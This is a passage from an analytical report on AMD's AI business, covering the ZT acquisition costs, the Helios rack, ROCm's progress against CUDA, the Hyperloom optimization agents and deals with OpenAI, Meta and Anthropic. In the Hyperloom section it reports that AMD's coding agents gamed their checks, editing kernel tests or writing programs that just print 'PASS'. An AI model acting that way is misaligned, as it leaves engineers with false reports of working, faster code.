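The actual amounts were smaller. According to AMD's *Form 10-K/A*, its amended annual report for 2025, AMD paid $3.2 billion in cash and 8.3 million of its own shares in March. The shares were worth about $850 million at that day's price of roughly $103. Sanmina paid $2.4 billion in cash and 1.2 million of its shares, which AMD valued at $154 million. AMD's net cost was about $1.5 billion, not counting a further payment to ZT's former owners in October.

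Even this is misleading, because ZT had a lot of cash. AMD got at least $1.2 billion with the company, and about $1 billion went to Sanmina with the factories. The factories also brought in $1.2 billion while AMD owned them. Little of that can have been profit, since AMD's annual report shows only $66 million of income from discontinued operations. ZT more likely collected unpaid bills and used up its stock of parts, which would have made the business less valuable to Sanmina.

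AMD also reports the payments after subtracting the cash it acquired with ZT and the cash that left in the sale. On that basis, it spent $2.0 billion in cash and issued 9.1 million shares, then worth roughly $1.05 billion. It received $1.4 billion from the sale, $1.2 billion from running the factories, and the Sanmina shares.

| Basis | AMD paid | AMD got back | Cost of the design teams |
|---|---|---|---|
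| Announced values | $4.9 billion | $2.55 to $3.0 billion | $1.9 to $2.35 billion |
| Payments at the two closings | $4.05 billion | $2.55 billion | $1.5 billion |
| All payments, adjusted for ZT's cash | $3.05 billion | $2.75 billion | $0.3 billion |

The lowest figure is probably closest to the truth, and AMD's accounts support it. Accounting rules include the value of an acquired workforce in goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to identifiable assets. AMD's 2025 acquisitions together added only $287 million in goodwill, according to the note *Goodwill and Acquisition-related Intangibles, net*. If Sanmina pays the full $450 million by 2028, AMD will have recovered more than it spent on ZT.

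Silo AI probably cost AMD more per person than ZT did. It had about 300 AI scientists and engineers, according to the head of Combient, a network of large Nordic companies that worked with it. At $665 million, that is $2.2 million each. AMD's net cash spending on all its acquisitions in 2024 was only $548 million, possibly because Silo AI had cash of its own. In that case, AMD paid at most $1.8 million per person. At those prices, $0.3 billion would pay for 135 to 165 people, and ZT's design teams were very likely larger than that.

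### Helios

AMD launched Helios in July 2026 (AMD, 2026). Each rack has 18 trays of four MI455X GPUs, 72 in all, and 18 of AMD's Venice server processors, which prepare data and supply the GPUs with work. The layout follows Open Rack Wide, Meta's standard for extra-wide cabinets, which other manufacturers can also build.

The GPUs have 31 terabytes of memory in total, or about 430 gigabytes each, compared with 288 on the MI355X. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about half a terabyte at 4-bit precision, which leaves most of the memory free for other data, such as the stored context of each user's conversation. Together, the GPUs can read 1.7 petabytes a second from memory. AMD had announced 1.4 petabytes in 2025 and improved the design before launch.

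Helios uses two networks. Inside a rack, the GPUs exchange data over Ethernet using UALink, an open alternative to Nvidia's NVLink. Traffic between racks uses AMD's Vulcano network cards and standard Ethernet. The links inside a rack carry up to 260 terabytes a second and those leaving it 43, according to 2025 AMD figures reported by The Stack. GPUs that constantly exchange results should therefore be in the same rack, while those that only combine their results at the end of a training step can be in different racks.

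AMD says Helios has 50 percent more memory than Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs, and 15 percent more peak speed at 4-bit precision. But its memory is only 6 percent faster, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can produce text. AMD also advertises up to 30 percent more output per dollar. This is an estimate for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and relies on AMD's projections of what customers will pay to rent the GPUs.

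In its March 2026 letter to shareholders, AMD credited the ZT purchase with speeding up its work on rack-scale systems. It is difficult to tell which parts of the Helios rack ZT's engineers designed. AMD first showed the rack in June 2025, less than three months after they joined, so the basic design probably predates their arrival. They more likely worked on later stages, such as making the rack practical to build, testing it and getting it running in customers' data centers. Those tasks also match Huang's job.

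So far, Helios has roughly kept to its schedule. In November 2025, AMD planned to begin deliveries to Oracle in the third quarter of 2026 and to OpenAI in the second half of the year (AMD, 2025). Lisa Su said that AMD shipped the MI455X in volume in the third quarter and that Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had all started up their first racks, but she did not say how many were running (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She expected a large increase in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to begin shipping their own versions. Building thousands of identical racks will test AMD's decision to leave manufacturing to its partners more than the first racks did.

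## How far has ROCm caught up with CUDA, and have large customers followed?

On a single machine, AMD's GPUs now run some popular language models about as fast as Nvidia's. AMD remains behind when many machines serve one model together, which is how the largest AI companies work. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have still placed huge orders for AMD's chips, but AMD offered shares or cash as part of those agreements.

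### The 2024 baseline

In December 2024, SemiAnalysis published *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), which got Lisa Su's attention. The article compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200 after five months of testing. Based on its specifications, the MI300X should have won, since it had more memory than either Nvidia chip and a peak speed a third higher at 16-bit precision.

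| Matrix multiplication, trillion operations a second | MI300X | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised, 16-bit | 1,307 | 989 |
| Measured, 16-bit | about 620 | about 720 |
| Measured, 8-bit | about 990 | about 1,280 |

One test multiplied matrices of the sizes Meta used to train Llama 70B. At 16-bit precision, Nvidia's chips reached 73 percent of their advertised speed and AMD's reached 47 percent, even though an AMD engineer had put together special software for the test.

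Patel and colleagues then trained four language models on single machines, using ordinary PyTorch code. With AMD's public software, the MI300X was slower than Nvidia's chips on every model at 16-bit precision. On models such as Mistral 7B, which uses a less common form of attention, Nvidia's chips were more than 2.5 times as fast. Just before publication, AMD supplied an experimental version of its software. With it, the MI300X beat both Nvidia chips on two Llama models but was slower than the H100 on the other two models. The MI300X could compete on standard models, but only with software that customers did not yet have.

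When training ran across two machines, the H100 was 10 to 25 percent faster than the MI300X, and the gap widened on larger clusters. Communication was also slower inside a machine, where two MI300Xs could exchange data at only 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 450 for any two H100s. Better software could not fix that, and AMD's GPUs did not get switches for this traffic until Helios.

Many of the software faults were basic. On AMD's GPUs, one of PyTorch's two common ways to request a matrix multiplication called the slower of AMD's two libraries. For a couple of months, PyTorch's built-in attention code ran so slowly that a modern CPU could have done part of the work faster. AMD fixed another attention bug internally in May 2024, but the fix didn't reach the public until October. Users also had to spend an hour or two tuning the matrix library for each model, and again after small changes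 to their code. Nvidia's library usually picked a good kernel by itself, and the testers found no Nvidia bugs.

Su accepted the criticism, and Patel said after meeting her that many changes were already under way, as TechSpot reported.

### Training since then

In 2024, Meta used the MI300X for inference but not for training its language models. This also hurt AMD's other customers, because Meta is PyTorch's main maintainer and the parts of PyTorch that Meta doesn't use tend to have more bugs.

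Meta now trains on AMD's GPUs. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adapted its systems to do this. Meta also uses Nvidia's GPUs and its own MTIA chips, and it mixes suppliers to cut costs and avoid depending on one of them. Training on AMD's GPUs is a major change from 2024, but Meta has engineers who can work around gaps in ROCm. A small laboratory might still have trouble training the same model.

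### Inference on one machine

SemiAnalysis tracks inference performance with InferenceX, a public benchmark that it updates as the software changes. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AMD's MI355X had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax-M3, a recent Chinese model. By AMD's account, the chip took the lead within days of the model's release, partly through early support for 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia then caught up quickly. The ranking on a new model can apparently change within weeks.

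AMD also fixes slow models much faster than it used to. In early 2026, its engineers took less than a month to make Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, respond up to 18 times as fast. A gain that large, though, is only possible if the software was very poor to begin with.

In an earlier comparison, SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia always offered more performance per dollar to customers renting GPUs for less than six months. Few cloud companies rented out AMD's GPUs, so rental prices were high. Those prices matter little to OpenAI or Meta, but a start-up may have no way to get GPUs except by renting them.

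### Inference across many machines

A language model first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It then generates its answer one token at a time, which mostly requires fast memory. In disaggregated inference, separate machines handle the two stages so that neither slows down the other. The machines have to transfer the model's stored context, about 290 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1.

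Large operators combine this with wide expert parallelism. DeepSeek-R1 contains 256 specialized subnetworks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Each GPU holds 32 experts if eight GPUs share them, but only four if 64 do, which leaves more memory for users' conversations. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times as much output per GPU from this method on a related DeepSeek model.

Open software for Nvidia's GPUs has offered both methods since early 2024, while AMD's first public instructions for combining them appeared in January 2026. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's individual improvements often worked alone but failed together. Two problems lowered accuracy, which a benchmark that measured only speed would have missed. In some multi-machine setups, DeepSeek-R1 scored almost zero on a test of school mathematics until AMD fixed the first problem. In July, a separate bug still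 lowered the score from about 94 to 80 percent when the system handled 64 requests at once, and AMD had declined to prioritize it.

The software for the MI455X was further behind. In July, wide expert parallelism did not yet work on the chip in any of the main inference programs, and PyTorch had no automated tests for the chip. AMD also has to test its kernels separately for the MI355X and the MI455X.

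SemiAnalysis introduced a harder test, AgentX, in August. Its earlier tests typically used 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. AgentX replays real coding-agent sessions, in which the median request has 140,000 tokens of input and fewer than 400 of output. Most of the input is text the model has already processed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) covers the MI355X as well as Nvidia's B200 and GB300. Systems that store and move old context efficiently do better on the test. In July, AMD's own inference engine, ATOM, still could not move this context to ordinary memory or disks when a GPU ran out of space.

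### ROCm 10 and Hyperloom

AMD released ROCm 10 and the ROCm.AI tools on August 27, 2026. It says a system with ROCm.AI runs inference 3.3 times as fast and training 2.4 times as fast as one with ROCm 7, which was released in 2025. *AMD launches ROCm.ai to accelerate agentic AI development* (Chen, 2026) gives the inference figure as "up to 3.3x", but AMD describes it as an average over three models: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

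AMD used eight MI355X GPUs on both sides of the test, so the figure doesn't compare AMD with Nvidia. The figure also includes more than the work of ROCm.AI's agents. For Kimi, AMD moved from version 0.16 to 0.22 of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, which many outside developers also improve. For GLM-5, it replaced a similar program, SGLang, with ATOM. The faster system ran a tuned version of ROCm 7.2, not ROCm 10.

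The agents' work comes from Hyperloom, the part of ROCm.AI that rewrites slow code. A user tells it which model to speed up and how long it may take. AMD's *Hyperloom* describes a loop of five steps:

1. A tool called Magpie runs the model and records what the GPU does and how long it takes.
2. An agent called TraceLens finds the slow kernels and estimates how fast the chip could run them. It also looks for operations that one kernel could do together.
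3. Hyperloom ranks the possible changes by how much time they should save and how much work they would take.
4. An agent called GEAK writes new versions of individual kernels, while another, Arbor, tries out changes to the whole system.
5. Hyperloom tests whether each change gives correct results and makes the complete model faster. It discards those that fail and continues until the time runs out.

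TensorWave's *AMD's Agentic Optimization Loop* describes an example of this work. AMD's agent found that the software lacked tuned settings for many of the matrix sizes in GLM-5, and it tuned 55 kernels. Together with a new kernel for converting numbers to 8-bit precision, this nearly tripled output per GPU. TensorWave also reports that AMD is now 13.6 percent ahead of an unnamed "leading competitor". AMD has invested in TensorWave, which rents out AMD GPUs.

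The results are hard to check because agents sometimes cheat. AMD had to stop them from editing the tests for their kernels, and one of its tools looks for programs that simply print "PASS". GEAK itself had a bug that made it time the old kernel instead of the new one. With better checks, one rewrite made a complete model 21.8 percent faster on the MI355X. The kernels that run a model's experts improved by only about 10 percent.

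Hyperloom takes its speed targets from InferenceX, so AMD's own use of it will probably help the models in that benchmark most. Hyperloom is open source, so users with unusual models can run it themselves if they have the GPUs.

### Claude on the MI355X

Anthropic used AI for an earlier step, getting its model to run on AMD's GPUs. At AMD's July 2026 conference, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described how one engineer connected Claude to a rack of MI355X GPUs, told it to get the machine working and left it alone for the weekend. 李 reports in *一周末打通AMD全套适配* that by Monday, performance had been climbing for days.

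Anthropic gave investors more details in November, ahead of its stock-market listing. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview took three days to get prompt processing for one internal model running at a usable speed, compared with 6 to 12 months by conventional methods. Claude wrote or converted nearly all the kernels with little human help, according to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026). This was probably the project Brown had described.

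The work did not cover generating answers or training, and it left some of the later tuning undone. Large services also have to coordinate many machines, which is where AMD's software is weakest. Even so, several months' work by dozens of engineers had been one of the main costs of leaving Nvidia.

李 argues that this labor cost was the real basis of CUDA's advantage. AI-written code may also help AMD more than Nvidia, because agents can read and change AMD's open-source compiler and kernels.

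But Nvidia can use the same tools. Shan and colleagues used agents to fix bugs in the inference software for both companies' GPUs. Agents also need GPUs to test their code, and AMD's developers still have less than a tenth of the stable GPU capacity that Nvidia's developers have. AMD was adding 8,000 GPUs in 2026, which would not close the gap, especially if each engineer runs dozens of agents.

If AI speeds up both companies' software equally, Nvidia's GPUs may well stay ahead on most models. AMD could still gain customers, because buyers also consider chip prices and the cost of switching, and AI has made switching much cheaper. But AI should also make it easier to switch to other Nvidia alternatives, such as Google's and Amazon's chips, so AMD won't necessarily benefit most.

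### Who is buying, and on what terms

AI companies describe their largest orders by the power the hardware uses. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* mentions a 246-kilowatt Schneider Electric design for Helios. If that is the power for one rack, a gigawatt is enough for about 4,000 racks, or roughly 290,000 GPUs.

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. AMD gave it warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for up to 10 percent of the company. By July 2026, OpenAI had been running its models on Helios for three months. OpenAI's head of infrastructure, Sachin Katti, expected to install racks on a massive scale starting around the end of the year.

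Meta made its agreement in February 2026 and also receives AMD shares as it buys GPUs. Most of its order is for a smaller version of the MI455X, with half the computing silicon and half as many memory stacks. Meta's engineers chose it for recommendation systems, which select the posts and ads that people see. According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's TBD Lab has no interest in this version because it is poorly suited to language models. The order is therefore weak evidence of how well ROCm runs language models.

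Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to use up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450-series GPUs, starting with 1 gigawatt in the first half of 2027. AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, the opposite of its arrangement with OpenAI, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* points out. Anthropic was already using the MI355X, according to AMD, and plans to use Claude to help develop ROCm. Anthropic also gets chips and computing capacity from other suppliers, including Google and SpaceX.

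The warrants make it difficult to treat an order as an endorsement of ROCm. OpenAI and Meta get their full allotment of shares only if they buy enough GPUs and AMD's share price reaches $600. Shan and colleagues estimate that the customers would then get back about $105 in AMD stock for every $100 they had spent on Helios racks. That stock would come at the expense of AMD's other shareholders. On those terms, buying the racks makes sense even if ROCm is considerably harder to use than CUDA.

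OpenAI can't count on getting the full amount, because the share price may never reach $600. The warrants also give OpenAI a reason to help improve ROCm, since it profits if AMD succeeds. Anthropic's order is better evidence of confidence in AMD's technology, because its engineers tested the hardware before it committed. But AMD's investment will also help Anthropic pay for GPUs.

Microsoft's return is also encouraging for AMD. Microsoft bought the MI300X, skipped the next two generations because of unreliable memory and poor software, and then chose Helios. Shan and colleagues believe most of its Helios racks will serve OpenAI, so OpenAI's warrants may also have influenced the decision.

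### Sales and the remaining hurdles

In late 2024, AMD expected about $5 billion in data-center GPU sales for the year, less than the $6 to $8 billion many investors had hoped for. Patel and colleagues put its market share in the mid-single digits, which implies a total market of around $100 billion, most of it Nvidia's. Kovar reports that AMD's data-center revenue rose 97 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure includes server processors as well as Instinct GPUs. Shan and colleagues expect Nvidia's revenue to keep growing rapidly too, so higher sales don't necessarily mean AMD is catching up.

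Liang (2026) writes in *AMD's Helios gains ground in challenge to Nvidia's CUDA* that AMD still has to make ROCm run stably in large clusters and deliver Helios on time.

A shortage of test machines has set back AMD's software testing. In July, its vLLM team was close to matching 90 percent of the tests that code changes must pass on Nvidia's GPUs before developers accept them. AMD then moved machines from the team to other work, and the team lost ground. AMD's network card also had no nightly inference tests under Kubernetes, the system that manages most inference clusters, while Nvidia's card did.

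Helios was also slow to enter production. Its trays contain many loose cables, a design Nvidia abandoned because it made assembly difficult. The electrical signals between the GPUs and switches are weak, so a rack needs more than 550 extra chips to restore them. The first racks are now running, but Anthropic's first gigawatt alone will require thousands more by mid-2027.
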